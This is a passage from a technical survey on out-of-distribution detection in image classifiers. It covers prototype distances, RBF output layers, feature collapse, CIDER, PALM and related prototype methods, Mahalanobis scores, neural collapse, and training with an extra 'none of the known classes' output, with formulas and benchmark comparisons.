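$$p_k = \frac{e^{-d_k}}{e^{-T} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-d_j}}$$

Dividing e^(−T) by the same denominator as the class probabilities gives the probability of "none of the known classes". The exponent −T contains no −‖φ‖² term, so that term no longer cancels. Far from every prototype, all the e^(−d_j) approach zero and the probability of "none" approaches 1. LeNet-5's loss for trainable prototypes already contained such a constant.

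Cheng, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Unified Classification and Rejection*, derive an equivalent formula by training K separate yes/no classifiers, one per class, and combining their outputs with a rule from the theory of evidence. The result is e^(g_k) / (1 + Σ e^(g_j)), where g_k is the score for class k. Setting g_k = T − d_k gives the formula above. With ordinary linear scores, the constant in the denominator would not be enough to reject unfamiliar inputs, because some of those scores grow without limit far from the data. Cheng and colleagues use prototype distances, train without outlier data, and add the usual cross-entropy loss because yes/no training alone can lower accuracy.

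This table compares the probabilities of the leading class for the prototypes at 0 and 4, with T = 9.

| Embedding | Squared distance to nearest prototype | Softmax, squared distance | Softmax, plain distance | Softmax with constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (on a prototype) | 0 | above 99.9999% | 98.2% | 99.99% |
| 2 (halfway between) | 4 | 50% | 50% | 49.8% |
| 7 (at the threshold) | 9 | 100% | 98.2% | 50% |
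| 100 (far away) | 9,216 | 100% | 98.2% | 0% |

The embedding halfway between the prototypes shows that distance alone isn't enough either. It passes the distance test, since 4 is less than 9, but the classifier can't determine which class is right. Pattern-recognition researchers call rejecting such inputs *ambiguity rejection*, and rejecting inputs that are far from everything *distance rejection*. Doing both requires both scores, or the single formula with the constant. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) uses two scores without a prototype head. It fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's embeddings, detects unfamiliar inputs by their low density under those distributions, and detects ambiguous ones by how evenly softmax spreads its probabilities.

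### Radial basis function outputs

A radial basis function (RBF) output avoids softmax altogether. It gives each class a score that is 1 when the embedding lies on the prototype and falls towards 0 with distance. The scores do not have to sum to one, so they can all be near zero. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the score

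$$S_k(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_k\phi(x) - m_k\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

where W_k is a learned matrix for class k, n is the number of coordinates in each prototype, and σ is a length scale that sets how quickly the score falls. The class with the highest score wins, and the system rejects the image if that score is below a threshold. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, uses prototypes of 512 numbers and σ = 0.1. At that setting, an embedding that differs from the prototype by 0.1 in a typical coordinate scores 0.61, and one that differs by 0.3 scores 0.01.

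Training treats each class as a separate yes/no question and minimises the sum of the K cross-entropies:

$$L = -\log S_y - \sum_{k \neq y}\log(1 - S_k)$$

Substituting the formula for S_y turns −log S_y into the squared distance to the correct prototype divided by 2nσ². This is the prototype loss of Yang and colleagues with a particular weight. The other terms push the embedding away from wrong prototypes, but only when it is close to them. Gradient descent trains the network and the matrices W_k, while each prototype is a running average of its class's embeddings. In *probly*, each update keeps 99.9% of the old average.

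The score S_k falls steadily with distance, so a threshold on S_k makes the same decisions as a threshold on the distance it is computed from. The exponential function therefore does not itself improve detection, but it gives a convenient scale from 0 to 1 and a loss that trains the distances directly. A score of 0.61 does not mean a 61% chance of being right, because the score depends on the choice of σ.

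Habib Zadeh and colleagues train a distance-based output layer without exponentials. Their loss is the input's distance to the correct prototype plus a penalty max(0, M − d_k) for each wrong class k, which is zero once the input is at least M from that class's prototype. They designed it to avoid vanishing gradients, where the training signal becomes too small to change the weights. A builder with outlier data can apply the same penalty to each outlier for every class.

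*Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Khanna, Ling and colleagues, 2025) stacks several RBF layers to make a more flexible head. Each layer scores how close its input is to each of a set of centres and outputs a weighted sum of vectors, one per centre. The final layer has one centre per class. Clustering sets the initial centres and widths, which gradient descent then trains with the yes/no loss.

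Stacking the layers caused a new failure. The early layers had no centres near one of the classes, so images of that class came out as the zero vector, and a later layer placed a centre at zero to label them. This was accurate on the training data, but inputs far from every centre also came out as zero and were assigned that class with high confidence. To prevent this, Khanna and colleagues passed an extra number from layer to layer. It is close to zero if the input was far from every centre in an earlier layer, and it multiplies all the scores in the next layer, so the scores for such an input stay near zero through the last layer. Training then produced centres so wide that every input counted as close, so the researchers also scaled down the scores of wide centres.

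The repeated multiplication shrinks the gradients, which limits how many layers the head can have. A four-layer version trained directly on MNIST pixels reached just over 97.5% accuracy, below what a simple convolutional network achieves. The main experiments therefore put four or five RBF layers on top of DINOv2 or CLIP, large pretrained image models whose weights stay fixed. The table gives AUROC on the OpenOOD benchmark with DINOv2 embeddings, listing near OOD before far OOD. The method in the last column needs no trained head and scores an embedding by its distance to the class means, scaled by the spread of the training embeddings and compared with its distance to the overall mean.

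| Known classes | Softmax confidence | Multi-layer RBF head | Relative distance to class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.7% / 90.3% | 96.0% / 97.6% | 98.3% / 99.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.9% / 87.3% | 89.2% / 93.2% | 95.2% / 97.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | 79.1% / 86.3% | 90.2% / 96.8% | 94.8% / 98.9% |
| ImageNet-1K | 67.8% / 73.0% | 78.8% / 92.6% | 83.8% / 96.3% |

In this table, the RBF head always beats softmax confidence, but the simpler distance score always beats the RBF head. With CLIP embeddings, the distance score is ahead in six of eight comparisons. The RBF head also lost 2.4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 with DINOv2. Someone starting with a strong pretrained model should therefore try distances to class means before training a special head. Adding layers to an RBF head did slightly improve its AUROC on CIFAR-10, while adding ReLU layers to an ordinary head lowered it, which supports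 Khanna and colleagues.

### Feature collapse

Every distance rule fails if the network gives an unfamiliar image an embedding close to a prototype. Researchers call this *feature collapse*. Suppose each input has two coordinates and only the first determines its class. A network can classify perfectly with an embedding that keeps only the first coordinate. The inputs (4, 0) and (4, 1000) then both have the embedding 4, which is the second prototype in the earlier example. No distance threshold can separate them, because the network discards their difference before the head computes distances.

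A network trained in the ordinary way can discard any information that doesn't help separate the known classes. The prototype loss may even encourage collapse, since discarding whatever varies within a class lowers the loss. Test accuracy does not reveal the problem. In a toy problem of two interlocking crescents in *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), networks with and without collapse classified equally well.

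Most remedies try to make distances in the embedding space reflect distances between inputs. They aim for a *bi-Lipschitz* network, which satisfies

$$a\,\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert \;\le\; \lVert\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\rVert \;\le\; b\,\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert$$

for all pairs of inputs, with constants 0 < a ≤ b. The lower bound prevents collapse because different inputs must get different embeddings. The upper bound stops a tiny change in the input from causing a huge change in the embedding.

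DUQ encourages this with a *gradient penalty*. For each training image, it measures how fast the sum of the class scores changes as the pixels change, and penalises rates that are too low or too high. The penalty takes a lot of computation and can make training fail. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ did not reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet with ResNet-50, and attributes this to the penalty. DUQ trained successfully with a different constraint and careful tuning. With SVHN as the OOD set, it then scored 88.7%, against 82.9% for an ensemble of networks and 89.6% for Deep Deterministic Uncertainty. DUQ's results had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, about four times that of Deep Deterministic Uncertainty.

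The replacement constraint was *spectral normalisation*, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. It works together with residual connections, in which a block outputs its input plus a correction, x + g(x). If g never stretches a distance by more than a factor L < 1, the correction can cancel at most a fraction L of any distance between inputs, so the block keeps at least 1 − L of it. The guarantee is weak for a deep network. With L = 0.9, eight blocks in a row are guaranteed to keep only a hundred-millionth of the original distance.

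In practice, even that guarantee usually doesn't hold. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) notes that most such methods let L exceed 1 because this works better. It proves instead that, under fairly mild conditions, residual blocks preserve distances between blurred versions of their inputs, so images that differ only in fine texture could still collapse together. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) found that batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales the network's internal values, can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12, so it needs its own limit. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces DUQ's network with one that satisfies both bounds by construction.

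Another remedy is to add a loss for reconstructing the input from the embedding, so that the network has to retain more information. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that this did not prevent collapse. Bi-Lipschitz constraints did reduce it, but most of the benefit came from the residual connections. Retaining more information can also reduce accuracy, as when the researchers forced a network trained on MNIST digits to encode colour and it performed worse on coloured digits.

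A bi-Lipschitz constraint needs a measure of distance between inputs, which is hard to choose for high-dimensional data such as images, according to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021). Pixel distance is a poor guide to content, since two photographs of sea lions in different poses can differ more in their pixels than a sea lion and a fur seal in the same pose. Preserving pixel distances may therefore help reject inputs that look very different from the training data, but there is little reason to expect it to improve rejection of near OOD images.

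Khanna and colleagues suggest that collapse is less likely in embeddings from large pretrained models, because such models learn from far more varied images and not only to separate the known classes. They found no comprehensive study to confirm this, but their results fit the idea. Simple distance scores did much better on DINOv2 embeddings than similar scores usually do on networks trained only on the known classes. Even so, the best near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K was about 84%, so many unfamiliar images still landed close to known classes. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, repeats a 2022 warning that the reliability of such single-network methods depends on the architecture and the training choices.

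## Training compact, well-separated class clusters

A distance threshold can reject unfamiliar images only if images of known classes land close to their prototypes and unfamiliar images do not. Yang and colleagues' prototype loss tightens each cluster but does not directly push the clusters apart. Later methods therefore train the embedding with two loss terms, one for compactness within a class and one for separation between classes.

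### The CIDER objective

*How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced CIDER, a clear example of this approach. A small extra network, the projection head, turns the embedding into a vector of 128 numbers. Dividing this vector by its length gives a vector z of length 1. The prototypes μ_k also have length 1, so z and the prototypes all lie on a sphere. The squared distance ‖z − μ_k‖² then equals 2 − 2z·μ_k, where z·μ_k is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so a smaller distance means a smaller angle.

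The *compactness loss* averages over N training images, where image i has the class y_i:

$$L_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot\mu_{y_i}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_i\cdot\mu_j/\tau}}$$

The *dispersion loss* involves only the prototypes:

$$L_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\left(\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}e^{\mu_k\cdot\mu_j/\tau}\right)$$

Training minimises L_dis + λL_comp, with λ = 2 and a temperature τ of 0.1. After each batch, the method moves every prototype slightly towards the new embeddings of its class and rescales it to length 1.

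The compactness loss is ordinary cross-entropy with cosines divided by τ as the logits. Suppose there are ten classes, τ is 0.1, and an embedding lies at 60° to its own prototype and at right angles to the other nine. The logit is 5 for its own class and 0 for the others, so its own class gets a probability of 94% and the loss is 0.06. At 20° the loss is below 0.001, and the gradient pulling the embedding toward its prototype is almost zero.

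The dispersion loss falls as the angles between prototypes grow. A pair of prototypes at 60° contributes e⁵, or about 148, to the inner sum, while a pair at right angles contributes 1. The closest pairs therefore dominate the loss, and training separates them first.

The 94% in this example also shows that the distance-softmax trap remains on the sphere. Distances on the sphere are bounded, but an unfamiliar image 60° from the nearest prototype would still get high softmax confidence. To reject images, CIDER instead scores each one by its distance to the k-th nearest training embedding, so the prototypes serve only to shape the embedding during training.

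Ming and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 with each loss alone and with both together. The table gives the AUROC averaged over five far-OOD datasets and for two of them separately.

| Loss | Accuracy | Average AUROC | LSUN (scenes) | Places365 (scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness only | 75.2% | 85.7% | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Dispersion only | 2.0% | 54.1% | 69.8% | 54.8% |
| Both | 75.4% | 87.7% | 96.3% | 73.4% |

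The dispersion loss alone fails because it does not tie an image to its own class. Adding it to the compactness loss raises the average by two points, but the result improves by more than ten points on LSUN and worsens by six on Places365, although both are sets of scene photographs.

Measurements on CIFAR-10 show more directly how the losses affect the embedding. The comparison includes the supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images with the same label together and pushes images with different labels apart without using prototypes.

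| Training loss | Average angle between class prototypes | Average angle from an image to its own prototype | How much further unfamiliar images lie from the nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67° | 25° | 12° |
| Supervised contrastive | 76° | 22° | 30° |
| CIDER | 88° | 21° | 43° |

CIDER's clusters are only slightly tighter than those from cross-entropy training, but the classes are 20° farther apart and the gap for unfamiliar images is more than three times as wide. Most of the benefit seems to come from the wider spacing between clusters.

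### Fixed or learned prototypes

CIDER updates its prototypes from the data during training, but a builder can instead fix them beforehand. The natural choice is to space them equally and as far apart as possible, which on a sphere gives a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between any two, or an angle of 96.4° for ten classes. Subtracting the average from K one-hot vectors and rescaling each to length 1 produces these prototypes. The arrangement needs at least K − 1 dimensions, so CIDER's 128 dimensions can fit up to 129 classes, but not ImageNet's 1,000.

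Fixed prototypes need no dispersion loss, and they can't become identical, which was a concern for LeNet-5's designers. The drawback is that their placement doesn't reflect how similar the classes look. The cat prototype is as far from the dog prototype as from the truck prototype, so the network has to enlarge the small differences between cats and dogs. This may help OOD detection. Ming and colleagues argue that a fox tends to fall between the cat and dog classes, and that a wider gap there makes it easier to detect.

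With ten classes, the two approaches give similar separation, since CIDER's learned prototypes reach 88° of a possible 96°. Learned prototypes matter more when there are too many classes for an equidistant arrangement, or when a class needs several prototypes whose positions aren't known in advance.

Training can update learned prototypes by gradient descent or by a running average of their images' embeddings. ProxyAnchor, an older method that starts from random prototypes and uses gradient descent, had an average FPR@95 of 66% on CIFAR-100, against 47% for CIDER, which uses a running average. ProxyAnchor also has no dispersion loss, so this comparison doesn't isolate the update rule. *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Gong and colleagues, 2024) compared update rules within one method and found that the running average worked better.

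### Several prototypes per class

A single prototype represents a class poorly if the class's images form several groups. Suppose the embedding is one number, and half the images of a class lie near 0 and half near 10. The best single prototype is at 5, where the class has no images. The distance threshold has to be about 5 to accept the class, so the classifier also accepts everything from 0 to 10. An unfamiliar image at 5 gets the best possible score. With prototypes at 0 and 10, a threshold of 1 accepts the class and rejects the image at 5.

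Lu and colleagues' method, PALM, gives each class six prototypes. It changes the compactness loss by replacing each class's term e^(z·μ_k/τ) with a weighted sum over that class's prototypes p_{k,m}:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{6} w_{k,m}\,e^{z\cdot p_{k,m}/\tau}$$

The weights measure how strongly the image belongs to each prototype. An algorithm recomputes them for every batch, dividing the images of each class evenly among its prototypes, and then sets the smallest of each image's six weights to zero. Another loss pulls prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. PALM rejects inputs based on their distances to class means in the embedding taken before the projection head.

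On CIFAR-100 and the same five far-OOD datasets, PALM averaged an FPR@95 of 31.3% and an AUROC of 93.0% over three runs, compared with 46.5% and 87.6% for CIDER. PALM's extra prototypes added only 1.2% to the number of parameters. However, its performance was sensitive to the temperature τ. Lowering τ from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the FPR@95 from 28% to 50%, and increasing it to 0.2 raised the FPR@95 to 53%.

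The improvement does not extend to near OOD. On the OpenOOD benchmark for CIFAR-100, PALM's far-OOD AUROC was 93.0%, compared with 77.8% for plain softmax confidence. On near OOD, softmax confidence scored 80.3%, PALM 76.9% and CIDER 73.1%. A likely reason is feature collapse, which training for tight clusters may encourage.

Using a fixed number of prototypes per class also causes some prototypes of different classes to nearly coincide. In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained PALM on CIFAR-100 and looked for *prototype collisions*, pairs of prototypes from different classes with a cosine above 0.99 (an angle of at most about 8°). Of the 600 prototypes, 55 collided, mostly between similar classes such as leopard and tiger, rose and tulip, or bus and train. An embedding near such a pair fits both classes equally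 well. PALM probably contributes to the problem by sharing images evenly among a class's prototypes. Even the spare prototypes of a simple class must then represent some of its images, and images at the edge of the class may look like the neighbouring class.

### Choosing the number for each class

*Adaptive Prototype Manifolds* (APM), the remedy in the same paper, sets the number of prototypes for each class once, before training. It computes embeddings of the class's training images with DINOv2. It then fits mixtures of Gaussian clusters to them and picks the number of clusters k that minimises the Bayesian information criterion:

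$$N_k \ln n - 2\ln \hat{L}_k$$

Here n is the number of images in the class, N_k is the number of parameters in a mixture of k clusters, and L̂_k is the likelihood of the data under the best such mixture. An extra cluster has to improve the fit enough to offset the penalty for its parameters. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and ln 500 is about 6.2, so a cluster with 21 parameters adds about 130 to the penalty. It is worth adding only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 65.

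APM then trains with losses similar to PALM's. A second component adjusts the distance score at test time, giving less weight to distances in classes whose prototypes are close to their own images and far from other classes. Together, the two components form APEX.

*Prototype Birth and Death* (PID), from an overlapping group of researchers, changes the number during training. In *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a prototype splits in two if its images are too spread out. The test is whether their variance, the mean squared distance to their own average, exceeds twice the average for that class's prototypes. The split follows the direction in which the images vary most. Deletion depends on a boundary score:

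$$B = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest prototype of another class}}{\text{distance to the nearest prototype of the same class}}$$

PID deletes prototypes that score below 2.5. For example, it keeps a prototype at distance 0.5 from another class and 0.1 from its own, which scores 5, but deletes one at distances 0.2 and 0.1, which scores 2. It splits prototypes from epoch 200 to 250 of the 500-epoch training and deletes them from epoch 250 to 300. After any change, it waits five epochs so that the network can adjust. On CIFAR-100, the number of prototypes rose to 726 and then fell to 168, fewer than two per class.

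These are the results on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34, averaged over the five far-OOD datasets. The ± figures are standard deviations.

| Method | FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 83.6% | 75.3% |
| CIDER | 46.5 ± 2.0% | 87.6 ± 1.0% |
| PALM, in its own paper | 31.3 ± 3.9% | 93.0 ± 1.1% |
| PALM, in both 2026 papers | 33.4% | 92.5% |
| APM | 30.1 ± 1.3% | 92.6 ± 0.6% |
| APEX | 29.3 ± 1.4% | 92.9 ± 0.5% |
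| PID | 25.3 ± 1.4% | 93.9 ± 0.5% |

Compared with the PALM figures in the 2026 papers, APM lowers FPR@95 by 3.3 points and raises AUROC by 0.1, while APEX lowers FPR@95 by 4.1 points and raises AUROC by 0.4. Compared with PALM's own three-run average, APEX lowers FPR@95 by two points but also lowers AUROC by 0.1. Differences of this size are well within PALM's variation between runs.

A control experiment in the APM paper also weakens the case for its rule. When the researchers randomly assigned the chosen numbers to the wrong classes, the FPR@95 was 30.8%, only 0.7 points worse than with the right assignment, so most of the gain came from something other than matching the number to the class. APM removed every collision under the paper's cosine cut-off of 0.99, but its closest pair of prototypes still had a cosine of 0.987.

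PID's gain is larger, at 8.1 points of FPR@95 and 1.5 of AUROC against the 2026 figures for PALM, or 6.1 and 0.9 against PALM's own average. But PID reaches its FPR@95 of 25.3% only with a splitting threshold of exactly 2.0 times the average variance. FPR@95 was 36.7% at 1.9 and 38.6% at 2.1, and none of the five other values tested beat the 33.4% reported for PALM. FPR@95 also jumped between deletion thresholds, at 29.2%, 31.1%, 25.3%, 32.9% and 29.0% for values from 2.3 to 2.7 in steps of 0.1. These jumps look more like variation between training runs than an effect of the threshold. If the researchers picked the settings by their scores on the test outliers, the 25.3% figure is too favourable.

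The 2026 papers average their near-OOD results over several datasets, which is misleading. On resized ImageNet pictures, PID reaches an AUROC of 96.0%, against 92.9% for PALM, but these pictures may contain the kind of artefacts that led Zhang and colleagues to drop some resized test sets from OpenOOD. When the unfamiliar images are CIFAR-10 photographs, softmax confidence reaches 76.3%, CIDER 73.3%, PALM 70.2% and PID 67.7%. On this test, each step that improved far-OOD detection made near-OOD detection worse.

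### Scores computed after ordinary training

All these methods require training the network in a special way. The alternative is to train with ordinary cross-entropy, compute the class means μ_k of the training embeddings afterwards, and measure distances to them. The usual choice is the *Mahalanobis distance*:

$$d_k(x) = (\phi(x)-\mu_k)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_k)$$

The matrix Σ describes how training embeddings spread around their own class means, pooled over all classes. Multiplying by its inverse makes a displacement count for less in directions where known images vary a lot. If the variance is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a displacement of 10 gives a squared distance of 1 in the first direction and 100 in the second, whereas the plain squared distance is 100 in both.

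Recent refinements also take little compute. Mahalanobis++ scales every embedding to length 1 before computing distances. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) adds the variance of an image's distances to the class means, because an image from a known class tends to be close to one mean and far from the rest. With ten classes, distances of 2 to one class and 20 to the others have a variance of 29, while distances of 12 to one class and 20 to the others have a variance of 6. Under the OpenOOD protocol, MahaVar improved on Mahalanobis++ for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

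*Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) computes class prototypes from the last three stages of the network. It scales each stage's outputs to length 1 and averages them by class, which gives one prototype per class and stage. To score a new image, the method finds its highest cosine similarity with any prototype at each stage and averages the three values. Between 5% and 10% of the training images are enough to compute usable prototypes. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over five outlier datasets was 95.0%, against 90.8% for softmax confidence.

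Like trained prototypes, this method is weak on near OOD inputs. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it beat softmax confidence on SVHN house numbers (96.3% AUROC against 79.8%) but did worse on CIFAR-10 photographs (67.6% against 75.7%). On ImageNet with a RegNet network, its average AUROC was 89.4%, below the 92.9% of ReAct, which clips unusually large values in the embedding. With a ResNet-50, the method beat ReAct, which scored 26.6%, and two other baselines, which scored about 31%. Scores so far below 50% suggest a fault in how the baselines were run, so the method's margin over them means little.

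Ming and colleagues tested most directly whether the special training is worthwhile, by applying the same Mahalanobis score to embeddings trained with different losses. On CIFAR-100, the average FPR@95 was 80% after cross-entropy, 67% after the supervised contrastive loss and 44% after CIDER. For a convolutional network trained from scratch, shaping the embedding therefore improved far-OOD detection much more than the distance formula did. On Places365 alone, the three figures were 85%, 78% and 80%, so the benefit depends on the outliers.

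### Neural collapse

Ordinary training already moves embeddings towards compact, separated clusters. If training continues long after the network fits its training data, the embeddings of each class shrink towards their class mean, and the class means spread out to equal angles around the overall mean. The output layer's weights line up with those means, and the network ends up assigning each input to the class with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues described this pattern in 2020 and named it *neural collapse*. Complete collapse is rare, but networks approach it to different degrees.

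The degree of collapse may explain when prototype scores work. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) compared many OOD detection scores on two networks, a VGG-13 convolutional network trained from scratch and a fine-tuned vision transformer. The known classes came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100's broader superclasses and Tiny ImageNet. The researchers sorted the OOD datasets into near, mid and far by their distance from the known classes in CLIP's embedding space. They then ranked the scores with statistical tests that group methods with indistinguishable results.

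On the convolutional network, scores based on logit size did best for near OOD, while scores based on class means, nearest neighbours and distance to the decision boundary did best for mid and far OOD. Prototype scores were less useful on the transformer. The most consistent methods there were GradNorm, which uses the size of a training gradient, and a score that measures how poorly the main directions of the training embeddings reconstruct a new embedding.

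Measurements of collapse fit these rankings. The convolutional network trained on Tiny ImageNet was close to collapse, so a known image had a cosine near 1 with its class mean, while an unfamiliar one tended to fall between the classes. The fine-tuned transformer had collapsed less, and its class means described its decisions less well. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that fine-tuning sharpens the boundaries between classes but disturbs the prototypes. Consistent with this, Khanna and colleagues got strong results from distances to class means on DINOv2 embeddings without fine-tuning.

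Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the learned embedding matters more than the choice of score. Their results support paying attention to how the embedding forms, but they tested only two networks on small images. None of the training methods they compared used a prototype loss, so the study does not test CIDER or PALM. Transformers can also have too few embedding dimensions for full collapse. Kim and Yoon point out that 1,000 equidistant ImageNet class means need 999 dimensions, while ViT-B's embedding has 768.

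Other work finds that collapse can hurt OOD detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites an earlier finding that embeddings close to collapse make OOD images harder to separate, and that scaling them to length 1 partly fixes this. According to *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026), collapse squeezes the embedding into a few directions, so the network cannot detect simple unfamiliar shapes. Ray (2026) tested CenterLoss in *Don't Collapse Your Features*. Like Yang and colleagues' prototype loss, CenterLoss pulls embeddings towards their class centres. Adding it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered the average OOD AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%, a drop about the size of the variation between random seeds in the CIFAR-100 experiments above. Ray also fitted the final stage of the detector on SVHN images and used other SVHN images as one of the three test sets, so both AUROC figures are probably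 too high.

These findings don't contradict CIDER's results, because neural collapse describes only where a network maps its training images. A network can reach neural collapse through feature collapse, which also brings unfamiliar images close to the class means, so tight training clusters don't prove that distance will identify unfamiliar images. A builder should also measure how far held-out unfamiliar images lie from the nearest prototype, since that distance changed far more than compactness did in Ming and colleagues' measurements.

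## Adding an output for none of the known classes

The prototype methods learn only from pictures of known classes, so nothing in their training controls where unfamiliar images land. A noise class adds examples of what to reject. The procedure is short:

1. Give the output layer K + 1 logits instead of K.
2. Collect outlier data and label all of it K + 1.
3. Fill a fixed share of every training batch with outliers.
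4. Minimise the usual cross-entropy loss over all K + 1 classes.
5. Reject a new image if class K + 1 gets the highest probability, or if its probability exceeds a threshold set on held-out images of known classes.

For an outlier, the loss is −log p_{K+1}, so training raises the extra logit and lowers the logits of the K known classes. For a picture of class 3, training raises logit 3 and lowers all the others, including the extra one.

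The builder has to choose what share of the training images are outliers. Hein and colleagues, who trained on noise images in a related way, made half of each batch noise. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) used 128 images of known classes and 256 outliers per step. If training averages the loss over each group separately and weights the two averages equally, the outliers get half the weight in the loss even though they are two thirds of the images. In the derivation below, s is the outliers' share of this weight.

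The method comes from early work on reading handwritten digits. In *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*, Bromley and Denker (1993) trained a digit reader to reject patterns that were not digits. Linden and Kindermann had already proposed training on random patterns as negative examples. Researchers then could either assign these patterns to an extra output or train all the existing outputs to stay low on them, and both methods are still used. LeNet-5's designers also described the constant in their loss as a "rubbish" class, although it needed no rubbish images for training.

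### What an ideal model learns

Let p(x) be the density of in-distribution images at x, which measures how common pictures like x are among them, and q(x) the density of the outlier data. If u is the probability that the model gives the noise class at x, the part of the average loss that depends on u is

$$-s\,q(x)\log u \;-\; (1-s)\,p(x)\log(1-u)$$

The first term comes from outliers at x and the second from known-class pictures at x. Setting the derivative to zero gives s·q(x)/u = (1 − s)·p(x)/(1 − u), and solving for u gives

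$$u(x) = \frac{s\,q(x)}{(1-s)\,p(x) + s\,q(x)}$$

The known classes share the remaining probability, 1 − u, in the same proportions as they would without outliers. For example, if weighted outliers are nine times as common at x as weighted known-class pictures, the noise class gets a probability of 0.9 and the known classes share 0.1.

The odds u/(1 − u) equal q/p multiplied by s/(1 − s). Changing s therefore multiplies every image's odds by the same factor and keeps their order, so the ideal model's AUROC and FPR@95 don't depend on s if the score is 1 − u. But s does affect which images are rejected if the builder rejects only when the extra class has the highest probability. An image with q = 9p gets a noise-class probability of 0.9 when s is one half, but 0.5 when s is one tenth. Setting a threshold on held-out known images avoids this problem.

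For the same reason, u is a true probability only if unfamiliar images are as common in use as outliers were in training. Suppose the builder trained with s at one half, and 1% of the images in use are unfamiliar. An output of 0.9 then corresponds to odds of 9 × 0.01/0.99, or a probability of about 8%. This correction also assumes that the unfamiliar images resemble the outlier data.

A builder can accidentally undo the method by dropping the extra logit at deployment and applying softmax to the other K logits. The known classes' probabilities then sum to one again, so an image that got a probability of 0.9 for the noise class could get near-certain confidence for a known class.

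### Training for uniform output instead

The second version keeps the K outputs and trains the network to give each class a probability of 1/K on outliers. Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed such a loss in 2018, and it became widespread through Outlier Exposure, a method by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich that uses large collections of real images as outliers. At the same time, Hein and colleagues developed a similar method that uses noise images and penalises the highest log-probability on each one.

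Bitterwolf and colleagues derive the ideal model for this kind of training as well. It gives class k the probability

$$p_k(x) = (1-u(x))\,p(k\mid x) + \frac{u(x)}{K}$$

where u is the same quantity as before and p(k | x) is the probability of class k among known-class pictures at x. With ten classes and u = 0.9, the top class gets at most 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19. It gets 0.1 if all the classes are equally likely. Both methods therefore lower the confidence on such an image, but the noise class also provides a separate estimate that the image is an outlier.

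The difference matters for an image that is familiar but ambiguous. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of sorting photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so a photograph of that side does not show which country issued it. Suppose there are 20 countries and the outliers are poker chips. A model trained for uniform output ideally gives every country 5% for both the common side of a coin and a poker chip, so no threshold on its confidence can tell them apart. A model with a noise class gives that class almost no probability for the coin and nearly all of it for the chip.

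### One model, several scores

A classifier with a noise class can reject images using at least two scores. The first is 1 − u, the total probability of the known classes. The second is the highest known-class probability, which for the ideal model equals (1 − u)c, where c is the top class's probability given that the image is in-distribution. The confidence of the uniform-output model is a third score, (1 − u)(c − 1/K) + 1/K. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that all three can be computed from the same two estimates, of whether the image is in-distribution and of its class.

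The scores can still rank images differently. This table has ten classes and four made-up images.

| Image | 1 − u | c | Highest known-class probability | Uniform-output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture of a known class | 95% | 99% | 94% | 95% |
| Ambiguous picture of a known class | 95% | 30% | 29% | 29% |
| Unfamiliar look-alike | 25% | 99% | 25% | 32% |
| Unfamiliar and unlike any class | 5% | 30% | 2% | 11% |

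The first score puts both known-class pictures well above the look-alike. The second barely separates the ambiguous picture from the look-alike, and the third ranks the look-alike above the ambiguous picture. If the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers, 1 − u is the optimal score. Otherwise, the estimate of u may be poor, and combining it with the class probabilities gives some protection.

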